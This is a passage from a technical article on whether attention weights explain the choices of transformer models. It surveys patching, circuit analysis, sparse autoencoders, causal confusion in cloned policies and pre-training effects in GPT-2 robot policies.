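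The best reply is that attention can answer a different question, which is how the policy matches the goal to an object in the room. Attribution might show that the word "milk" in the goal and the milk in the room both favoured "grab milk", but finding out whether a particular head used the goal to find the object requires looking at the heads. Bastings and Filippova agree that the role of attention is worth studying and that scores for single words can't fully explain a deep network.

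Text classification may have been an unfair test of whether attention weights explain predictions. Random attention weights barely affect performance on it, but translation gets much worse when a network weights all words equally. In an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, equal weights reduced a translation network's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 18.5. The household policy has to match a goal with a list of objects, which seems more like translation than like classifying a review.

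Attribution doesn't always do better in practice, either. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same left-to-right design as GPT-2. One test kept mainly the tokens with high scores and measured how well this preserved the output. The other removed mainly those tokens and measured how much the output changed. Higher is better in both, and each cell gives the averages for the two models over five datasets:

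| Scores | Keeping important tokens | Removing important tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.768 and 0.507 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 and 0.467 | 0.878 and 0.493 |
| Random | 0.427 and 0.365 | 0.779 and 0.499 |

Attention was almost as good as gradients at finding tokens that preserve the output, and clearly better than chance. But removing those tokens changed the output about as much as removing random ones, possibly because the remaining tokens contained the same information. Gradient × input passed the removal test on only one of the two models.

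Heat maps of either kind may not help people much. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 people into nine groups and showed them the predictions of a network that identifies birds in photographs. Eight groups also saw explanations, each group's from a different method. The participants then judged when the network would be right or wrong. Five of the methods highlighted parts of the image, and people who saw these maps did not do significantly better than people who saw no explanation.

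The maps came from attribution methods, not from attention weights as the paper's title suggests. These methods included layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bastings and Filippova discuss as an alternative to attention. The result is therefore a problem for both sides, though it concerns usefulness to people rather than faithfulness. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what change to the image would have led to a different prediction, worked significantly better. For a household policy, one might be "with apple in the goal, it would have grabbed the apple".

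### From recurrent classifiers to GPT-2

The early results don't transfer directly to GPT-2, because it uses attention at a different stage. In the classifiers, the attention weights determine how much each word's vector contributes to the final score. The household policy applies its attention heads earlier, then averages the resulting vectors (mean pooling).

GPT-2 depends on attention far more than a BiLSTM does, because its heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. Making all 144 heads attend equally to every token would probably do much more damage than uniform attention did to the BiLSTM classifiers. Any single head may still matter little, since others may do the same work.

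Mixing information between words probably makes attention less informative in GPT-2 too. In the classifiers, attention was most informative when each vector still represented one word, which in GPT-2 is true only of the first layer. Abnar and Zuidema's comparison of raw attention with blank-out fits this.

Dangal and Shakya tested GPT-2 itself in July 2026, in the experiment on articles, prepositions and punctuation mentioned earlier. They added a constant δ to the attention score of each of these tokens:

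s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + δ

The largest value tested, δ = 2, makes the exponential of the score 7.4 times as large before the softmax rescales the weights. GPT-2 was run on 100 texts with each of ten random seeds. The largest improvement at any distance was 0.33 percentage points, and no improvement was statistically significant. Yet GPT-2 does use these tokens, since replacing the prepositions before a target word with line breaks lowered the word's probability by 0.028 on average, though replacing other words had a similar effect.

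This evidence against attention is weaker than it first appears. The experiment applied the same δ to every head in every layer, so benefits in some heads could have cancelled harm in others. Dangal and Shakya confirmed only at a distance of five tokens that attention to the chosen tokens rose by 16–24%, and their before-and-after figures are for two other models. At longer distances, attention may hardly have changed. They also don't clearly define the measure they report in percentage points. The experiment suggests that a general shift of attention has little effect on GPT-2, but it can't show whether a particular head matters for a particular choice.

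They also argue that a model's loss of attention over distance doesn't predict how well it finds facts in a text. Their main comparison, between OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, doesn't support this. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, and OPT picked the right name out of four more often (84.0% against 58.5%), as one would expect if attention mattered. But both models did better at longer distances, where attention was lower, although the spacing between the facts also changed. GPT-2 scored below the 25% expected by chance, so the test isn't useful for judging it.

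Another experiment on a language model found no match between attention and behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted differently worded messages while a model was working and measured its attention to them. The message that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only message that did have an effect ranked third of five in attention. The model seemed to attend more to unusual wording. The comparison covers only 36 cases. It also averages attention over all heads in one layer, so it could have missed a head that mattered.

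Attention looks more useful when a program searches many heads for patterns. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier can distinguish a language model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones using attention patterns alone. But a head's pattern could change as a result of an error elsewhere in the model, without contributing to the incorrect output. To test whether the heads that the classifier used most affect the output, the paper also compares the effect of switching them off with that of switching off random heads.

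### Explanation in which sense

Whether attention explains a prediction depends partly on what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to show how responsible each word is for the output. The experiments give little support for reading attention weights this way, except in networks with little mixing or on tasks where a few words decide the answer. Layer 11, head 4 in the household policy might be one of these exceptions, but its weights can't establish that.

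If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of alternative weights does not count against it. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the right test is then to ask people whether they find it convincing. But the students in Pruthi and colleagues' study found misleading weights nearly as convincing as the original ones, so plausibility is not enough for anyone who wants to check a policy for unwanted behaviour.

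The experiments are all consistent with the weaker claim that attention weights show one part of the computation, because none of them gives evidence against a head having used the weights it computed.

Under a causal definition, a head explains an action only if changing the head would change the action. An experimenter can test this in GPT-2 by overwriting one head's attention weights and leaving everything before that head unchanged. Bastings and Filippova describe an argument that attention can never meet this definition, since nobody can change it while keeping every other variable in the network the same. That requirement seems too strict, because the later layers' response is part of the effect that the experiment measures.

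## Testing an attention reading by changing heads and inputs

If layer 11, head 4 helps the household policy choose the milk, changing the head's output should change how likely the policy is to choose it. If the head attends to the milk because the goal requires it, changing the goal should change where the head attends. Either prediction could be false, so testing them is more informative than drawing more plots.

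### Three ways to remove a head

Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets a head's output to zero. Later layers may depend on the head's usual output, so zeros can disturb them even if the head has nothing to do with the choice in question. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, also warns that zeros lie outside the range of values a model normally produces.

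Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes only what varies within the set. If every input in the set had milk as its goal, the average would still favour the milk, and the head would wrongly look unimportant.

Resampled ablation copies the head's output from another real input. The copied values are realistic, but the result depends on which input they come from. In the toy policy from the first section, the three methods give quite different results for the same head:

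| Replacement for the head's output | Probability of "grab milk" |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Zeros | 27% |
| Average of a milk goal and an apple goal | 35% |
| Output from the apple goal | 13% |

### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend choosing the other input deliberately, so that it differs from the first in one respect only. In the toy policy, the clean input has the goal "milk" and the corrupted input has the goal "apple". The experimenter runs the policy on both, then runs the corrupted input again with one internal value copied from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the result as

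recovered share = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD is the logit difference, here the pre-softmax score of "grab milk" minus that of "grab apple". A share of 0 means that the patch did not change LD, and a share of 1 means that it fully restored the preference for milk.

A head's output depends on its attention weights and on the value vectors it copies, and each can be patched without the other:

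| Copied into the run with the apple goal | Logit difference | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.86 | 0 |
| Attention weights only | −2.29 | −0.17 |
| Value vectors only | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Whole head output | 0.65 | 1 |

The clean attention weights make things worse, because they put more weight on the goal token, which now favours the apple. The toy head attends mainly to the goal in both runs, so the thick line to "goal milk" doesn't explain why the policy prefers milk to apple. The copied vector explains most of it. (The two separate shares don't add up to 1 because the head multiplies weights by values.)

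Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. Suppose the policy grabs the milk only if one head detects it in the goal and another detects it in the room. If both signals are missing from the corrupted run, restoring one head does not bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either head in a clean run breaks it. If instead either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the behaviour back and corrupting one has no effect.

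Heimersheim and Nanda usually trust the logit difference most as a measure of a patch's effect. Probabilities can mislead, since adding 2 to a score may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can mislead too. A patch that damages the whole network may lower the score of "grab apple", which looks like a partial recovery of the preference for milk. Checking both scores separately helps catch this.

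Patching every head of GPT-2 small takes 144 extra runs for each pair of inputs. Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda mention as a fast approximation, estimates all the effects from one run on each input and one backward pass:

estimated change in LD = (z_clean − z_corrupted) · ∂LD/∂z

Here z is the value to patch, such as a head's output, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The formula is exact if the logit difference is linear in z. This holds for the toy head's output, but the relationship can be far from linear for attention scores. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 10 higher than the second's in the corrupted run, which gives it a weight of 0.99995. If its score is 10 lower in the clean run, patching in the clean scores reduces its weight to 0.00005, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.0009. Attribution patching is therefore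 better for finding candidates than for confirming them.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference is 3.56.

"Interpretability in the Wild" began with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one component passes directly to another. This identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 that push the output towards the right name. The paper examined the attention weights only after that. At the last token, the three heads gave the right name an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they attend to a name and copy it.

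Wang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the heads copy the names they attend to. First, they compared how much a head attended to a name with how much its output raised that name's score, and found a correlation above 0.81. Second, they passed names through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended to nothing else. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

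Two other heads attend to names in the same way, so they would look like the three helpful heads in an attention plot, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. They are examples in GPT-2 of the problem illustrated by the toy head with the flipped sign.

To find out why the three helpful heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues patched only the inputs to those heads' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 were responsible. When patching removed their signal, the helpful heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

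This account implies that GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting that the other name occurs twice. Repeating both names should therefore cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they instead added another mention of John, the name already repeated, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They concede that someone could have found these examples without studying the heads, but the account still correctly predicted how GPT-2 would behave on new inputs.

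Wang and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. Their 26 heads reproduce 87% of the logit difference when the other heads' outputs are replaced with averages. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would best expose differences between the circuit and the full model. With the same heads removed from both, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference.

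### Heads that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three helpful heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally contribute little, took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes this, but they didn't test it.

A head can therefore be important even if ablating it has only a small effect. But the compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so about 30% would still be visible.

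An experimenter can limit this problem by holding the other heads' attention weights fixed while changing one head. But heads in the same layer can't react to each other, and layer 11 is the last layer of GPT-2 small, so only the last feed-forward layer and the final rescaling can respond when layer 11, head 4 is removed from the household policy. Other heads might still have been doing the same work as head 4, so it would be worth removing groups of heads as well.

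Besides compensation, the choice of method can cause a search to miss a head. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search on the name task by patching one head at a time, without path patching, and found at most one of the three helpful heads. When they measured the effect on the probability of the right name, they found one of the three by swapping names and none by adding random noise to the name's vector. The noise also made a useful head in the first layer look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts how the network normally works, and they recommend swapping words.

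### How GPT-2 small compares years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the model GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" to complete with two digits. On average, the total probability it gave to years after the start year (after 32 in this example) was 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for the other years.

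Several heads attend from the end of the sentence to the start year's digits, "32". Hanna and colleagues replaced these digits with "01" along selected paths and found that the heads only pass on the start year, while feed-forward layers, mainly the last three, do the comparison. Someone who saw only an attention plot might wrongly conclude that the heads determine the end year. Likewise, a head in the household policy could locate the milk while the feed-forward layers determine whether the policy grabs it, walks to it or leaves it alone.

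GPT-2 kept 89.5% of its original performance when it received the real year only along the identified paths. When those paths were corrupted and the rest left intact, it gave the wrong years 36.6 percentage points more probability than the correct ones. Other circuits of similar size did well only if they shared enough of the same paths.

Hanna and colleagues also found that the vectors reaching the feed-forward layers were arranged in order of the start year. Removing the dimensions that showed this order hardly affected performance, even though the order looks like a natural basis for comparing years. A clear pattern outside the attention weights can therefore also fail a causal test.

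The same circuit also operates on sentences that call for an earlier year. Given a sentence about something that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts a later year. Someone who had tested only the original template would have overestimated GPT-2's ability to compare years.

### What a head writes

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studies what attention heads add to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers label each direction, called a feature, by reading the texts in which it is active.

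Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each attention layer of GPT-2 small and inspected the ten features most closely linked to each of the 144 heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. For example, one head in layer 10 copies digits and helps complete web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on each task more than removing any other head in that layer did. Layer 11, head 4 could similarly select objects at some steps and do something unrelated at others.

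The autoencoders also filled a gap in the explanation of the name task. Wang and colleagues had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal represents. The features suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and". To check this without the autoencoders, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of two attention layers with outputs from altered sentences:

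| Change to the sentence | Share of the logit difference that remained |
|---|---|
| New names and extra text, with the repeated name on the same side of "and" | 93% |
| "and" replaced by "alongside" | 43% |

An autoencoder for the household policy could similarly show whether a head that attends to the milk writes something like "milk", "first object in the goal" or "object within reach". However, Kissane and colleagues relied partly on their own judgement to label features, and their autoencoders don't rebuild the outputs perfectly. The method also doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular token.

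### Why a head attends where it does

Recent work addresses this last question by splitting attention scores into features. Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream (apart from rescaling). If the stream at position i is a sum of features fₐ, and at position j a sum of features g_b, then

sᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b (W_Q fₐ) · (W_K g_b) / √d

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features leave out. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

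Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, the model completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The heads responsible attend to "Sally" partly because that position carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed this feature only from the key computation, the model gave generic aunt names instead.

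They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, and they suspect that later heads compensated. Fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention weights of all other heads fixed. Their method explains scores one pair of positions at a time, so it doesn't directly show why a competing token lost.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that responded to a mismatch between countries. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written features for Zambia into the position of "a", so the mismatch couldn't be inferred from the two words alone. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

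Other researchers look for the relevant parts of the residual stream without using such features. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) traced signals between heads in GPT-2 small on the name task and confirmed by intervention that these signals affect later heads. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) developed methods for finding the signals that cause a head to attend to a token.

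### Changing the scene

Changing the input is often easier than changing the network. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this for agents that play Atari video games. Researchers often explain such agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter, and some of these maps are made from attention weights. Atrey et al. found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and none of those three used attention.

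They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour follows. Such a claim predicts what should happen when the scene changes. They tested three examples in versions of the games that let them edit the scene itself:

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A map highlighted a gap in the wall, as if the agent had learned to aim at it. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlight didn't reliably follow the gap.
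- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was highlighted almost as strongly as the player. Changing the score harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the highlighting hardly changed.
- Enemies near the player in Amidar seemed to be highlighted more. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

In the Amidar score test, the agent's behaviour depended on the highlighted object, but the strength of the highlight didn't show how much. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

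Scene edits also need care because they may change more than the experimenter intends. For example, moving the milk can also change which object is nearest.

### Policies that copy a side effect

Changing the input is especially important for cloned policies, because they can learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can predict the expert's braking from the light. When that policy drives the car, it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed.

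To test this, they trained policies for simple control tasks and Atari games with and without the expert's previous action in the input. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse. They report the same pattern from an earlier driving experiment, in which a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert better but covered 46% less distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

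*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this error the copycat problem. It also occurs in GPT-like policies. In *Quantization-Free Autoregressive Action Transformer* (2025), training and validation losses sometimes fell while the policy's rewards got worse, which the paper attributes to causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it as an unsolved hazard and cites robot policies that ignore their instructions.

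The household policy could have this problem because its input includes its own past actions. If the expert nearly always grabs the milk after walking to it, the words "walk to milk" in the history predict "grab milk" even without the goal. A policy that relied on this cue would do well on the expert's records, but if it walked to the wrong object, it would probably grab that object.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, 2026) tested much larger models for this kind of error. They fine-tuned seven models on records of agents doing household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. At selected steps, they replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong and kept the rest of the input the same. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as fine-tuning went on.

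The models' average attention to the task description also fell during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues point out that later tokens can carry information about the task, so this alone doesn't prove that a model ignores the task. The swapped tasks test this more directly. In one, a model correctly restated that it should put two cellphones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

### A protocol for "grab milk"

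The reading "layer 11, head 4 selects the milk" can be tested in a similar way. Suppose the bold line ends at the mention of milk in the room, not the one in the goal. The protocol below is an illustration with invented numbers and no reported results.

1. Find steps where the goal asks for milk and the policy has just opened a fridge that contains milk and juice. Both can be grabbed, and the history should mention neither.
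2. Write down the prediction before looking at any results. Averaged over all rows, the head should give more weight to the drink named in the goal, and its output should raise that drink's score relative to the other's.
3. Replace "milk" with "juice" in the goal only. The head's attention should move to the juice, and the policy should grab it.
4. Restore the goal and exchange the names of the two drinks in the observation only, leaving their positions unchanged. The attention should follow the milk to its new place.
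5. Copy the head's output at every position from the run with the milk goal into the run with the juice goal, and then the other way round. Repeat this with only the attention weights and only the value vectors.
6. Do the same for randomly chosen heads, including some from layer 11.
7. Check whether the attention also follows the goal in GPT-2 before fine-tuning.
8. Repeat everything on several hundred episodes and with other pairs of objects, including episodes in which the policy fails.

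The separate patches in step 5 are a strict test because the causal mask keeps the value vectors of the visible objects identical in both runs. If the head selects an object in the room, copying only its attention weights should recover nearly as much as copying its whole output, and copying only the value vectors should recover almost nothing. The toy head gave the opposite result.

Suppose the logit difference between milk and juice is 3 with the milk goal and −3 with the juice goal, and copying the output of layer 11, head 4 from the milk run into the juice run raises the juice-goal difference to −1.8. The recovered share is then (−1.8 + 3) / 6 = 0.2. Whether that share is large depends on the other heads. If all 144 heads were equally likely to have the largest effect, this head would rank first by chance 0.7% of the time. Last-layer heads might have larger effects in general, so the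 head should also be compared with the other 11 in its layer, among which it would rank first by chance 8.3% of the time.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 can't read the policy's object vectors, so step 7 needs a substitute. One option is to give GPT-2 the objects as a written list. Another is to use the policy that Li and colleagues trained with GPT-2's weights frozen.

Counting one step from each episode is best, because steps within an episode resemble each other. If the attention moves as predicted in 90% of 400 episodes, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

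Several outcomes would count against the reading:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The goal changes and the policy grabs the juice, but the head still attends to the milk | The head doesn't select the object that the goal asks for |
| The names change places, but the attention stays where it was | The head responds to position, not to the milk |
| The attention moves as predicted, but patching the head has no more effect than patching random heads | The head's attention follows the choice without contributing much to it |
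| The policy still grabs the milk when the goal is juice | The policy isn't following the goal at this step, whatever the head attends to |

The third result would need a follow-up in which the experimenter patches several similar heads together, in case they have the same function. If GPT-2 already shows the pattern before fine-tuning, the head may still help select the milk, but the policy didn't have to learn the pattern from the household tasks.

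Testing many inputs matters because a head can work for some and not others. Luger and colleagues found a head that links the two tokens of years such as 1776. Its attention patterns and features suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested the years one by one, it attended strongly only for those up to 1986.

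## Which attention patterns come from fine-tuning and which from pre-training

The household plots don't show whether the heads learned from the planner's records to attend to goal objects or already attended to the items of a list in pre-trained GPT-2.

To find out whether an attention pattern comes from pre-training or fine-tuning, researchers compare the model's attention before and after fine-tuning. They can also train the same kind of network from random parameters, or from parameters pre-trained on other data such as images, and check whether the pattern still appears. Some of the best evidence comes from GPT-2 policies for controlling simulated robots, where the inputs and actions contain no words.

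### Return-to-go and the locomotion maps

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on recordings of simulated robots that run, walk or hop. One of them, Hopper, has a single leg. Its state is a list of 11 numbers and its action a list of 3. Reid and colleagues used the input format of the Decision Transformer, which turns a recording into one long sequence:

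R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action, and R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from step t to the end of the recording:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_N

If the last three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, the last three returns-to-go are 6, 5 and 3. Training resembles behaviour cloning, because the policy learns to predict the recorded action. But its input also includes how much reward followed, so it can learn to distinguish actions in good attempts from those in bad ones. When the policy controls the robot, the future rewards are unknown, so the user enters a target instead (typically 3,600 for Hopper) and subtracts each reward as it comes in. The return-to-go therefore sets the goal, as the sentence about the milk does in the household policy.

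GPT-2 averaged 80.1 over nine datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. A Decision Transformer without pre-training averaged 74.7. ImageGPT, which has GPT-2's architecture but learned to predict image pixels, averaged 3.7.

To find out why the two pre-trained models differed so much, Reid and colleagues plotted their attention weights on one Hopper dataset, averaged over all heads of a layer. They added a randomly initialised model for reference:

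| Layer | GPT-2 | Image model | Randomly initialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Tokens 3, 6, 9… positions back | Mostly recent tokens | Tokens 3, 6, 9… positions back |
| Middle | Earlier returns-to-go | One particular state | Same as in the early layers |
| Last | The first return-to-go | Nearly even over earlier tokens | Nearly even over earlier tokens |

Attention goes back in steps of three because each time step adds three tokens to the sequence, and states attend to earlier states and actions to earlier actions. The randomly initialised model does this too, so the pattern doesn't require language pre-training. The paper doesn't make clear whether Reid and colleagues trained that model before plotting its attention. If they did, the model learned the pattern from the recordings. If they didn't, the pattern probably arises because tokens of the same kind enter through the same input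 layer and so have similar vectors.

The attention to returns-to-go in the middle and last layers appeared only in GPT-2. Reid and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may therefore condition more strongly on the goal.

An attention sink could produce part of the same pattern. The first return-to-go is also the first token of the input, and GPT-2's sink depends on its position vectors. Reid and colleagues seem to have kept those vectors, since they report replacing them in a separate experiment on a smaller model. A sink wouldn't explain why the middle layers also attend to the second return-to-go, in position 4. GPT-2's sink is also weaker in the last layer, where the attention to the first return-to-go was most striking. So the inference may be right, but the maps can't establish it. Lowering the target from 3,600 to 1,800 and checking how much each policy's actions change would test it directly.

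The image model is also a poor comparison because it scored 5.7 on the dataset used for the maps, so its map shows the attention of a policy that hardly works. Its attention could be concentrated on a single state because of its image training or just because fine-tuning failed.

### A policy that can't look back

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, repeated these experiments with a randomly initialised network of the same size as GPT-2. Reid and colleagues' Decision Transformer had less than a hundredth of GPT-2's parameters, so their scores mix the effect of pre-training with that of size. Takagi also trained policies that saw only the current time step and therefore had no earlier steps to attend to. The scores are averages of two training runs:

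| Robot | GPT-2, 20 steps | GPT-2, 1 step | Random start, 20 steps | Random start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 81.3 | 67.7 | −0.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 48.4 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 49.2 |
| Walker2D | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 35.6 |

With 20 steps of history, pre-training helped only on Hopper. With a single step, the pre-trained GPT-2 did about as well as it had with 20 on all three robots, while the randomly initialised network failed completely on Hopper and in one of its two runs on Walker2D.

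This result shows that a GPT-2 policy can reach the same score on Hopper without attending to any earlier return-to-go, state or action, so Reid and colleagues' maps of where a policy attends are unlikely to explain why GPT-2 scores higher. The policy in the maps may still have used its history, since it was a separate network with access to earlier inputs.

Takagi proposes that language pre-training gives GPT-2 "context-like information" that replaces the missing steps. To locate this information, Takagi put one pre-trained layer at a time into an otherwise random network and trained the network on Hopper without history. Every layer except layer 1 (counting from zero) sped up learning.

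### Pre-training on random sequences

If GPT-2 brings something from language that helps it control robots, then pre-training on data without language should help less. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this with a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. The chain had 100 states and random transition probabilities unrelated to the robots. A transformer learned to predict the next state in the chain's sequences, just as a language model predicts the next word, and then went through the usual fine-tuning.

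The table gives average scores over 12 datasets, with 20 random seeds for each:

| Pre-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Random numbers, each independent of the others | 71.3 |
| Markov chain, each state depends on the last five | 71.8 |
| Markov chain, each state depends on the last one | 73.6 |

Pre-training on data from a Markov chain helped more than pre-training on Wikipedia, with a quarter as many updates. Longer dependencies in the chain, which are more like those of language, didn't improve the result.

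The row for independent numbers reveals the most about attention. Earlier tokens in such a sequence carry no information about the next one, so a head has nothing useful to attend to. Pre-training on these sequences still raised the average by 3.6 points, and a learned habit of attending to the right token can't explain that gain. The paper suggests that pre-training probably makes the later optimisation smoother, and that useful features are unlikely to transfer from such unrelated data.

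These experiments used a small transformer, not GPT-2, and the paper shows no attention maps. GPT-2 was trained on far more text and might have gained more from it. The results are therefore evidence about why pre-training helps, and they don't contradict what Reid and colleagues saw in their plots. They do weaken the inference from those plots to an explanation of why pre-training helps. GPT-2's language pre-training may well make it attend to returns-to-go and may also raise its scores, without the attention being the reason for the higher scores.

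### Patterns that fine-tuning leaves in place

Takagi also measured how far back each layer attends. For a token at position i, the attention distance is

dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (i − j)

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on position j. Takagi averaged this over positions and compared the networks at the start of training with the same networks after four rounds, by which time GPT-2 already scored well. In most of GPT-2's layers the distance had hardly changed. In the randomly initialised network it had changed a lot. GPT-2's parameters had also moved very little, so stable attention is roughly what one would expect.

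Attention distance is a coarse measure. A head that attends only to the token 10 positions back has the same distance as one that splits its weight evenly between the current token and the one 20 positions back. The networks in this comparison had also trained on single time steps, which put little direct pressure on their long-range attention. Takagi's policies had only one attention head per layer. If GPT-2's query and key parameters went into a single wide head, as the settings suggest, the dot products of the original 12 heads were added before the softmax, and the resulting patterns are not those of any head in the original GPT-2. Takagi also warns that the analysis covers few datasets and essentially one random seed.

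In *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 small for the same robots and kept its 12 heads per layer. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted action changed. On Hopper, heads 1, 5 and 10 of the first layer had the largest effects. All three attend almost entirely to the latest token, which is the current state, both before and after fine-tuning.

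The reason lies in their parameters. A head's score for a pair of tokens depends on the product of its query and key matrices. If we call this product A and leave out the scaling,

score(i, j) = xᵢ A xⱼᵀ

If the vectors x consist of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected score is 0 between two different tokens and the sum of the diagonal entries of A between a token and itself. In a head whose matrix has a large positive diagonal, each token will therefore attend to its own position, whatever the tokens mean. For example, if the vectors have 64 numbers, A is the identity matrix and we divide scores by √64 = 8, a token's score with itself averages 8. Among 60 tokens, its own position gets roughly 97% of the weight.

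Zhao and colleagues call a head a Markov head if all the diagonal entries are positive and are on average more than eight times as large as the others in absolute value. In the first layer, heads 1, 5 and 10 met both conditions before and after fine-tuning, and no other head met both at either time. Heads 3 and 4 had positive diagonals before fine-tuning but not after, so fine-tuning did change some of the other heads.

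The paper also offers a proof that fine-tuning can't turn a Markov head into an ordinary one within a limited number of training steps. The proof bounds each step by the learning rate times the size of the gradient. But Adam, the optimiser Takagi used for these policies, rescales its steps, so they can be large even when gradients are tiny. The measured matrices are therefore better evidence than the proof.

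Here the pattern left over from language training is also the one that matters most to the action, but it doesn't explain much. A head that attends only to its own position moves no information between tokens, so its effect must come from how it transforms the current state, which an attention plot doesn't show. An average over all heads, like the maps of Reid and colleagues, would also blend these three heads with nine others.

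A pattern inherited from pre-training can also hurt performance. In PointMaze, where the policy has to navigate a maze and remember where it has been, GPT-2 did worse than a Decision Transformer trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the Markov heads. Most of the gap closed when they let the policy learn how much weight to give each head, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that those three heads in particular were responsible.

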